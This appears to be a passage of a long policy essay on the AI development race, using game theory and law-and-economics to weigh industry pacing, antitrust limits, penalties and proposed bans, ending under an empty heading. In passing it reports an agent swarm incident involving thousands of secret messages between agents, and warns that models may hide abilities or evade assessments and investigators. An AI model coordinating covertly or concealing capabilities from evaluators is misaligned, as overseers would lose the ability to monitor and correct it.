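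Amodei proposed such a policy in September. He worried about recursive self-improvement and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, misbehaving as OpenAI's had in July, could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for slowing down, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

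*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, explains how one company's example might spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This pressure could give companies a competitive reason to be cautious, which none of the three economic models includes. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence while also drawing them towards better practices.

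Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on more capable successors, though the model can do safety work at once. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every company. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

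Outsiders can't easily check any of this. As Tech Trenches pointed out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides for itself when it is ready to start and what counts as safety work. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, among the risks it described to investors before its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepted that some delay was real, because a false statement in that document could have legal consequences. The law therefore made the delay more believable, although it didn't require Anthropic to hold back.

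### Whether rivals followed

Rivals have copied the easier parts. OpenAI also promised to let in outside evaluators, but according to thezvi neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases don't look like a slowdown, but Google may have trained the models well before Hassabis backed one, so they don't prove that it is still speeding up its research.

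OpenAI has proposed limits that all companies would share. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can monitor their models better. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) reported that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Perplexity is also hard to use as a shared limit, according to Exame, because companies test on different data and later training can make a model more capable without changing the score.

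Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay in support, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs were applying comparable standards. That uncertainty prevents restraint in an assurance game. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that OpenAI did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen to one that didn't. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

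### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to oversee its models through internal controls, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

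Gan used the three-lab model to estimate what such an accord could do. If the audits pushed every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra from what they use to serve customers, because safer research makes speed less dangerous for them. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4%.

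The accord could help in a way that Gan's model leaves out. Auditors who see unreleased models could tell a company whether its rivals are racing in secret, which would make the threats in Fudenberg and Koh's model more effective. But the signatories don't have to publish their audit results, and an audit that only the audited company sees doesn't reassure its competitors.

### Why companies can't simply sign a contract

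Companies could sign a contract to stop dangerous research, let inspectors check, and fine anyone who cheated, but the contract might break competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law. This law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and agreements to fix prices or limit production are the clearest violations. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and each company would have less to fear from the other two. A court might see that as an ordinary agreement to limit production, even if the companies' real motive was safety.

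Some agreements between competitors are legal. Gan explains that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and efforts to set standards by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Companies could probably defend shared methods for testing models more easily than a shared limit on how fast they improve them. But a law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

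Each company can still lawfully decide on its own to slow down. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable promise to slow down together, and competition law is an obstacle to that. A court would not enforce a contract that broke that law. Congress could solve this by exempting such agreements from competition law. It could also set the limit itself, and then the companies would not need a private agreement.

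### The charge that leading firms want protection

Competition law treats these agreements as suspect for good reason, since companies have often used noble causes to keep out competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of today's leading companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made the same complaint about Amodei's November proposals.

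The timing has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for the option of a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic published its second essay eleven days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But a stock index was adding the company at the same time, which forced some funds to buy, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

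Bueno de Mesquita replied that even a self-interested company may want rules for the whole industry, because they would free it from having to cut back on safety to keep up with its rivals. In this case the company's self-interest also benefits the public. Hockey players wanted a helmet rule for a similar reason.

The reply doesn't refute the charge, because measures that make a race safer can also enrich the leading companies. If more firms mean more danger, keeping newcomers out reduces the danger, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Unlike costly audits, a ban on dangerous research would cost little to obey for a startup that could never have afforded the research. But it would keep the companies that can afford it in their current order.

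Suppose stopping now would be worth 10 to the leading company and 2 to its challenger, instead of 6 to each, and racing would still be worth 3 to each. The leader would then ask for a ban and the challenger would oppose it, even if they agreed completely about the danger.

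## How a ban changes what each company stands to gain

Suppose a law forbids the research in the two-company example. A company that proceeds anyway faces an expected penalty, e, which is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it multiplied by the size of the punishment. For instance, a 10% chance of losing 20 is an expected penalty of 2. Proceeding alone is now worth 8 − e instead of 8, and proceeding alongside the rival is worth 3 − e instead of 3. A company that abstains faces no penalty, so it still gets 6 if its rival abstains and 0 if its rival proceeds.

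If B abstains, A gets 6 by abstaining and 8 − e by proceeding, so A abstains if e is above 2. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by abstaining and 3 − e by proceeding, so A abstains only if e is above 3.

| Expected penalty | Both abstain | Both proceed | Proceed alone | Abstain alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0 | Proceed |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 | Proceed |
| 2.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
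| 4 | 6 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Abstain |

An expected penalty of 1 works like a tax. Both companies continue the research, and it remains as dangerous as before. Raising the expected penalty to 4 ends the race, because each company then does better to abstain whatever the other does.

Between 2 and 3, a weakly enforced ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Both companies abstaining is now an equilibrium, but so is both racing. If p is the probability that the rival abstains, a company gets 6p on average by abstaining and (8 − e)p + (3 − e)(1 − p) by proceeding. Abstaining is the better bet when

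p > 3 − e

With an expected penalty of 2.1, abstaining is a company's better choice only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will abstain too. That threshold falls to 50% at an expected penalty of 2.5 and to 10% at 2.9, so in this range even a small improvement in enforcement can greatly reduce how sure a company needs to be. With four rivals, an expected penalty of 2.5 is enough only if each rival is at least 84% likely to abstain.

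Companies with more to gain from racing need a bigger deterrent. In the earlier case, the leader gets 10 if both companies stop, and the challenger gets only 2. The challenger would get 8 by proceeding while the leader abstains, a gain of 6, so only an expected penalty above 6 will stop it. An expected penalty of 4 would stop the leader but not the challenger, which would break the law and get 4 instead of 2. The leader, which had probably asked for the law, would get 0.

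### The limit on fines

The economist Gary Becker (1974) treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. In his theory, people break the law if they expect to gain more than they could by spending their time and money on something else. Lawbreakers can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

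For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the expected penalty matters, so a 50% chance of losing 5 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing 250. Catching people takes police, courts and lawyers, while a fine costs society almost nothing because the money changes hands. The cheapest way to deter such people is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Becker thought the cost of catching offenders helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

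If companies can hide their research, a larger fine can make up for a low chance of punishment, but only up to the value of the assets the authorities can seize. The expected penalty must be above 2 for abstaining together to become an equilibrium, and above 3 for abstaining to be best whatever the rival does. If the authorities caught only 1% of breaches, the fine would have to be more than 200 to meet the first condition and more than 300 to meet the second. But if they can seize assets worth only 8, the chance of punishment must be above 25% to meet the first condition and above 37.5% to meet the second, however large the fine.

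Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment proof". Steven Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million.

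The problem is worst for small companies. A startup with assets of 2 would lose only 2 even if punishment were certain, so no fine would reliably stop it. For a company with assets of 40, a 5% chance of punishment is enough to reach the lower threshold, and 7.5% is enough to reach the higher one. But if the payoffs in the race were also five times as large, the required chances would again be 25% and 37.5%.

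Shavell considered making other parties liable, such as a parent company or shareholders, provided they have assets and some control over what the company does. If the investors behind an AI company also stood to lose 8, the necessary chances of punishment would halve, to 12.5% and 18.75%. Shavell also considered requiring a minimum amount of assets. A government could require this of anyone who runs enough computers to do the forbidden research, although the requirement would also keep out small firms with harmless plans.

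How a company's leaders feel about risk also matters. People with experience of the courts often say that raising the chance of punishment deters better than making the punishment harsher. In Becker's theory, this is true only of people who like taking risks. If the founders of AI companies do, doubling their chance of being caught would deter them more than doubling the fine.

### Why a ban can deter more than liability

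To deter a company, a fine only has to be larger than what the company gains by breaking the law. In the example, that gain is 2 or 3, so the fine can be much smaller than the harm the research could do, even if everyone else would lose thousands in a catastrophe.

Liability works less well than a ban here. Suppose the law allows the research but makes the company pay for any catastrophe it causes, and the chance of one is 10%. A company with assets of 8 can pay no more than 8, so its expected payment is at most 0.8, which is too little to change its choice. Under a ban, the authorities can punish the research whether or not it causes a catastrophe, so the chance of punishment can be much higher than 10%.

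Shavell found a similar difference between two kinds of liability. Under strict liability, people pay for any accident they cause, so taking care only reduces their chance of having to pay. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care owe nothing. This gives them a stronger reason to be careful, and it can work even on people who couldn't pay for all the damage they might cause. A ban works in the same way, because a company that abstains from the banned research faces no penalty.

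### Punishments that come too late

So far the authorities have always been able to collect the penalty from a company they catch. But they might be unable to penalize a company that wins a race to build very powerful AI. The government might depend on the company's models, or the models might be able to outwit investigators. A severe enough catastrophe could also leave no working courts to punish anyone.

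*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes between defendants who can't pay and defendants the law can't catch. An AI company that won the race would resemble the second kind. It would have plenty of money, but nobody could make it pay, so raising its fine or requiring it to hold more assets wouldn't help.

Suppose a company that breaks the ban has a 50% chance of escaping punishment in one of these ways. A fine of 8 is then an expected penalty of only 4, even if the authorities detect every breach. They would have to detect more than 75% of breaches to bring it above 3. Even with perfect detection, the expected penalty is below 3 if the chance of escape is more than 62.5%, and below 2 if that chance is more than 75%.

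A company that has already broken the law may also have a reason to hurry, since winning the race could save it from punishment. The threat of a huge fine could therefore make the company run a secret project more recklessly.

Slow courts cause a milder version of the same problem. In the repeated game, each company valued a payoff 20% less for every three months it had to wait. At that rate, a fine of 8 that is certain to arrive in two years counts as only 1.3 today. It would have to arrive within about a year to count as more than 3. Few companies are that impatient in ordinary business, but one that expects the race to end in two years might be.

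### Prison, dissolution and stopping the work

The threat of prison, unlike a fine, isn't limited by the company's assets, because it applies to the people who make the decision. Shavell noted that fear of prison might restrain people who would take the risk if they had only money to lose.

Suppose a chief executive personally receives a tenth of whatever the company gains. Breaking the ban gains the company 2 if its rival abstains and 3 if its rival proceeds, so the executive gains 0.2 or 0.3. If going to prison would be as bad for the executive as losing 4, a 10% chance of prison is equivalent to losing 0.4, which outweighs either gain. A fine on the company would deter it whatever its rival does only if the chance of being fined were above 37.5%. For a founder who receives a fifth of the gains, the chance of prison would have to be above 15%.

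Prison is expensive for the public, who pay for guards and buildings. Becker observed that a sentence of a given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside, which suggests that a short one might be enough to deter a highly paid executive. Prosecutors would still have to prove who ordered or knew about the research, which could be difficult in a large company. If the company has become too powerful to punish, its executives probably have too.

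A government could also dissolve the company by revoking its charter, the legal document that allows it to exist. The company would then lose its future profits as well as its assets. A startup with assets of 2 might expect another 6 in profit from its legal products, so losing its charter would cost it 8. A 26% chance of this would bring the expected penalty above 2, which no fine could do. However, dissolving a company doesn't undo its research. Its researchers could take what they know to another company, and anyone with a copy of its models could keep using them.

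The remaining option is to stop the work before it pays off, for example through the power to block training that Amodei proposed. Suppose a company's rival abstains, and the authorities stop the company's project after it has wasted 1 on it, but impose no fine. The company is left with 5, only 1 less than if it had obeyed the law. Breaking the law would therefore still be worth trying unless the chance of being stopped were more than two-thirds.

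This deters much less than a fine of 8. But if the authority stops a project in time, the project can't cause a catastrophe, whereas a fine may come after one. Stopping the work also doesn't depend on the company remaining weak enough to punish. Shavell similarly noted that rules imposed in advance don't depend on how much money someone has, but they work only as well as the authority can design them. The authority would also need to know about a project before it finished, which is harder than proving a breach years later. A sensible ban would probably combine a power to stop projects with penalties for attempting them, since neither works well alone.

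### What companies expect of each other

A law can also change behavior without changing anyone's payoffs. Richard McAdams's *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) gives the example of a country where people haven't settled which side of the road to drive on. If the government announces that everyone should drive on the right, people will expect others to do so and will want to do the same, even if there is no penalty for driving on the left.

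The announcement creates a focal point, an outcome that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. This works when people mainly need to know what others will do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. According to McAdams, coordination problems require only the right expectations, while cooperation problems like the prisoner's dilemma require a change in payoffs.

An expected penalty of 2.5 is too small to guarantee obedience by itself, but a well-publicized ban could give each company enough confidence in its rival to obey. Publicity would not help if the expected penalty were 1.

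*Expressive Law*, an experimental paper, goes further and suggests that law may have its largest effects through coordination. According to the paper, penalties change behavior only at the margin, whereas a change in expectations can move a whole group from one equilibrium to another. McAdams was more cautious. He did not claim that this effect was more important than punishment, and he warned that the theory needed testing and that the experiments available to him hadn't dealt with law specifically.

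Private organizations can create focal points too, so AI companies might not need a law for this, but a law can have advantages. McAdams lists publicity, uniqueness and the reputation of officials among them. A company may hear about several competing pledges and not know which one its rivals take seriously, but there is usually only one law. The rule also has to be clear. Drivers know exactly what to expect from each other under "drive on the right", while the White House Accord doesn't specify how fast anyone may develop AI. A vague ban would have the same weakness, because two companies could each believe that they were obeying it and that the other was cheating.

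People can also learn about a risk from a law. McAdams later developed this idea alongside the one about coordination, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* If legislators ban an activity after studying it, others may conclude that it is more dangerous than they thought. This could help with the optimistic company that restarts a race because it underestimates the risk. But AI companies know far more about their own research than legislators do, so a vote in Congress may not change their minds.

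### Why officials might not enforce the law

In *The republic of beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu argues that the usual economic account of law assumes that passing a law changes what people gain and lose, and leaves out the people who enforce it. But a fine affects a company only if an official decides to impose it. According to ThePrint, many of India's laws are very well drafted but have little effect because the police, magistrates and other officials ignore violations.

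Basu illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8. A fine of 2 for failing to cooperate solves the problem by reducing the 8 to 6 and the 2 to 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Basu then adds a third player, who decides whether the fine applies and also has payoffs.

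| Third player's choice | Both others cooperate | At least one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the fine | 1 | 1 |
| Don't apply it | 0 | 2 |

Everyone obeying the law is an equilibrium. The two players cooperate because they expect fines, and the official is willing to apply the rule when there is nobody to punish. But the same written law has another equilibrium, in which both players break it because they expect the official to do nothing, and the official does nothing because punishing them would leave the official worse off.

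The situation is worse if the official can decide whether to enforce the law after seeing what the players do. Once somebody has broken the law, the official gets 2 by ignoring the violation and 1 by applying the fine. The players know this, so the threat of a fine doesn't deter them. With these payoffs, the law works only if the official commits in advance to enforcing it or has some other reason to enforce it.

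Officials might hesitate to punish a leading AI company because doing so could hurt the stock market or help China. The company doesn't need to bribe anyone if officials already think enforcement would be bad for the country.

The expected penalty therefore depends on what companies believe about officials. Suppose investigators would detect 60% of breaches, and a company has assets of 8. If officials would punish 60% of the breaches they learned about, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.6 × 8, or 2.88, which is almost enough to make abstaining best in every case. If companies come to believe that officials would punish only 40%, the expected penalty falls to 1.92 and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the law and the investigators' methods haven't changed.

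A company that obeys the ban has a strong interest in enforcement, because it gets 0 if its rival proceeds and 6 if the authorities stop the rival. Letting companies sue rivals that break the ban would make enforcement depend less on officials' willingness to act. It might also encourage false accusations, and the company suing would still need evidence and a court willing to rule in its favor.

### Where sanctions help and where they suppress useful work

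A ban that works can still be a mistake if the research wasn't dangerous enough to justify it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when it makes sense to restrain a race. In its model, some players always develop AI safely, some always develop it unsafely, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Over time, players tend to imitate those who do better.

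In the main example, safe players move one step per round at a cost of 1, while unsafe players move 1.5 steps and pay nothing. The two players also share earnings of 4 each round according to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, but a player who was unsafe throughout loses everything with probability r.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability r. As a group, they do better to be safe if 1.5(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, if r is above about 33%.

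An individual player has a further reason to be unsafe, because it can take the whole prize from a safe opponent. Against one safe and one unsafe opponent, an unsafe player would win a whole prize from the safe one and half a prize from the unsafe one, before allowing for disaster. A safe player would win half a prize from the safe opponent and nothing from the unsafe one. The unsafe player therefore wins three times as much and finishes 1.5 times as fast, which multiplies to a 4.5-fold advantage. Safe behavior spreads only when 4.5(1 − r) is less than 1, which means r is above about 78%.

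This gives the model three zones:

- **Risk below 33%:** players choose to be unsafe, and do better as a group that way.
- **Risk between 33% and 78%:** players choose to be unsafe, although they would do better if all were safe.
- **Risk above 78%:** players choose to be safe without any regulation.

Only the middle zone needs sanctions. This zone grows as more players join the race, because it is more likely that at least one of them will be unsafe and win. Players who copy their opponents don't help much in a short race, because an unsafe player's lead from the first round is enough to win.

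In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe player also risks being found out and losing its earnings for that round. In a short race this makes almost no difference, even if the chance of exposure is 50% in every round, because the player can still win the prize. The result was the same when exposed players lost their earnings in all later rounds. A fine based on a company's current sales could fail for this reason if the company expected a much larger reward for finishing first.

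In a very long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize, so the threat of exposure is effective. But regulation can do harm in such a race when disaster is unlikely, because players may already be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and closer monitoring makes them even more cautious. Companies that think they are close to automating AI research presumably see themselves in the short race, where monitoring alone has little effect.

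Slowing unsafe players down works better in the short race. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe players slow an unsafe opponent by giving up some of their own speed. This reduced unsafe development in the middle zone, sometimes even when it slowed both players equally. The real-world equivalent would be taking away a company's computing power or blocking its training runs, which again favors stopping the work over fining the company.

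When these sanctions hurt their target a lot and the player imposing them only a little, they also discouraged unsafe development in the low-risk zone, where it would have left the players better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding safe players by speeding them up avoided this problem, but usually reduced unsafe development less in the middle zone. They concluded that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and that sanctions may be better when the risk is clearly high.

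The two-company example can also show over-regulation. In the case where both companies are better off racing, each gets 7 if both proceed. An expected penalty above 7 would make both abstain. Each would then get 6, which is 1 less than without the ban, and their customers would miss out on whatever they would have gained.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposed punishing only players who promise to be safe and then break their promise. Players who refuse to promise are not punished. In the middle zone, refusing brings little advantage, because many players act safely with partners who have promised and unsafely with everyone else. In the low-risk zone, players can refuse and take risks freely. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compared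 this scheme with punishing all unsafe players and found that punishing only broken promises reduced unsafe development in the middle zone without over-regulating the low-risk zone.

This argument against a ban leaves out harm to everyone except the companies, because the model measures success by the players' average payoff. It would be a good argument if unsafe companies endangered only themselves and each other. If each disaster also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the company, the low-risk zone would end at a risk of about 17% instead of 33%, and greater harm to outsiders would shrink it further. A company that honestly refuses to promise anything can still cause a catastrophe that harms people who never agreed to the risk.

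## What the law would forbid and how breaches would be found

Officials can punish a company only if the law makes clear what it forbids and somebody notices the breach. Politicians and companies put forward several proposals in the autumn of 2026 that differ widely in what they would forbid.

### The proposals

The most sweeping bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the sponsors' summary defines a system as advanced if its training took 10^25 operations or more. After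 the pause, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face forced dissolution, a "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The bill has little chance of passing for now. Republicans control Congress, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds. President Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill will also lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

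Representative Ro Khanna of California announced a narrower bill on 28 September. It would ban AI that can improve itself and change its own objectives without human input, at least until the federal government had created proper safeguards. Common Dreams reported that the bill would also put independent auditors inside every frontier developer. Developers who disabled kill switches, logging or containment systems, or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system, would face criminal penalties.

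California's state government has recommended limits of its own. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described a plan under which companies would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI models doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. If a company couldn't prove it was following the rules, a court could bar it from developing further models until it did.

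The legislature returns on 7 December. The cap may be dropped, since the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plan and praised several parts of it but did not mention the cap. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect only in January 2028. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027, so he wants lawmakers to use a faster route. An urgency measure would take effect on signing but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ends.

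Dario Amodei proposes a speed limit rather than a ban, and considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would limit companies to about four generations a year, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would allow 26. But the rule wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation could be, and older models could keep helping to build the next generation during the wait.

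| Proposal | What it would restrict | What triggers it | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Capability | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution | Introduced in Congress |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Work on advanced AI | 10^25 training operations | The same | Part of the same bill |
| Khanna | Self-improving AI, at least temporarily | Method | Criminal penalties | Announced in September |
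| California | AI-run AI research above a set share of computing power | Method and quantity | Court limits on further development | Recommendations |
| Amodei | Using a new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | Method and time | For Congress to decide | Proposal, with a voluntary 14-day version at Anthropic |

### Forbidding a capability

The permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill bans AI systems based on what they can do, regardless of how a company built them. The wording on superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the bill itself, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New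 Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains.

On the day of the first summary, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The term usually means AI that is about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Such a model would fall under the first definition but not the second, so the earlier wording might have permanently banned a product that customers could already use.

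Critics of a capability ban can object that superintelligence has no workable definition. "Human performance" could mean that of an average adult or the best expert alive. The result also depends on which tasks are listed. A model that beats people at 49 of 100 tasks is legal, but adding three tasks it is good at makes it illegal, because it now beats them at more than half, 52 of 103. Such vagueness matters especially in criminal law, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The president has made the term even less clear by telling his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

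Supporters can reply that Congress could state the law's aim and leave an agency to choose the tests and revise them as models change. An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition of advanced AI by rule. The agency could also test for specific abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, instead of measuring intelligence as a whole. Amodei has suggested checkpoints of this kind, where a model that reaches a defined level of capability can't advance until the company shows that it has certain safety properties, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

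This reply works well for deciding which models need approval, but it is a less convincing basis for sending people to prison unless the agency publishes its tests before companies start the work.

A more serious problem is that the ban is meant to stop companies from building superintelligence, but nobody can test a system before it exists. The bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of superintelligence, which could happen only after somebody had built it. Inspectors could test unfinished models during training, but Amodei warns that powerful models may evade assessments. A model that hid its abilities would appear legal until it was too late to stop the company from building it.

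A ban defined by superintelligence would cover some harmless work, such as a tightly controlled model that outperforms people at most desk jobs. It would miss a system that was superb at designing viruses but mediocre at everything else. The bill tries to close that gap by also covering any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But no laboratory can test for that ability directly, so the department would have to rely on indirect measures.

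### Forbidding a quantity of computing

A limit on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, avoids many of these arguments. A company can estimate the number before training starts, and an inspector can check it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning all AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute.

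Choosing the threshold is harder. The European Union's AI Act also uses the Sanders–Casar figure of 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The 2025 bill in Congress used 10^26, ten times as much. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably already exceeded the lower figure. A pause at 10^25 would therefore stop companies from training models much weaker than those their customers use now, including large ones meant only for translation or for reading medical scans.

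A fixed threshold would miss more dangerous work every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Suppose they halve the requirement each year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24 in three, when it would become legal despite being just as dangerous. An agency could lower the threshold to keep up, but the ban would then cover more and more ordinary work.

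Small experiments also fall below the threshold. A company could run a thousand of them at 10^22 operations each, using 10^25 in total, without any single one coming near the threshold. A law could count them together, but someone would have to decide which experiments belong to the same project.

Measuring training compute also does little to show how a company uses a finished model. More than 1,000 AI agents took part in OpenAI's July incident and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The danger came partly from so many agents working together, but training the model would have taken the same amount of computing if OpenAI had run only one.

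### Forbidding a method

A ban on AI building AI comes closest to what worries the companies most. Casar says the Sanders–Casar bill targets recursive self-improvement, but according to Stan, the sponsors' summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Khanna would temporarily ban recursive self-improvement outright.

AI already does a great deal of ordinary work at these companies. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A law against any use of AI in AI research would forbid nearly all of that work, including bug fixes, security patches and most research on safety.

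A law that applied only when no human took part would have the opposite fault of forbidding too little. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude could lead about 26% of the company's research and development tasks, up from none in February, with people only supervising and giving general directions. It said Claude never worked fully autonomously, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. So a ban on self-improvement "without human input" might forbid nothing that Anthropic was doing. A company could stay legal indefinitely by keeping a person in the process, even one who approves 1,000 experiments in an eight-hour day and has less than 30 seconds for each.

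California's cap avoids this problem by measuring how much computing power AI-run research uses, whether or not anyone is watching. A cap also lets the state allow some research and forbid the rest. It resembles the common rule in Gan's model, which set the same research share for every lab, but it would cover only AI-run research.

But the state would have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by relabelling their work, as Wiblin points out. For example, a company that used its new coding assistant to rewrite the company's training software could call that a product test. The definition could also discourage safety research. Anthropic recently devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety, and it would have a reason to cut AI-run safety work if that work counted towards the cap.

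A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also allows more research as the company buys more chips. If the state sets the cap at 5% and a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, the company will have 16 times as much after two years. Its 5% allowance will then equal 80% of the computing power it started with. To hold the research at a constant level, the state would have to halve the cap every six months or limit the absolute amount of computing power used for it.

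Even a well-drafted ban on this method would miss dangerous discoveries that people make themselves. It would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, which began with a test of hacking ability.

### Forbidding a result

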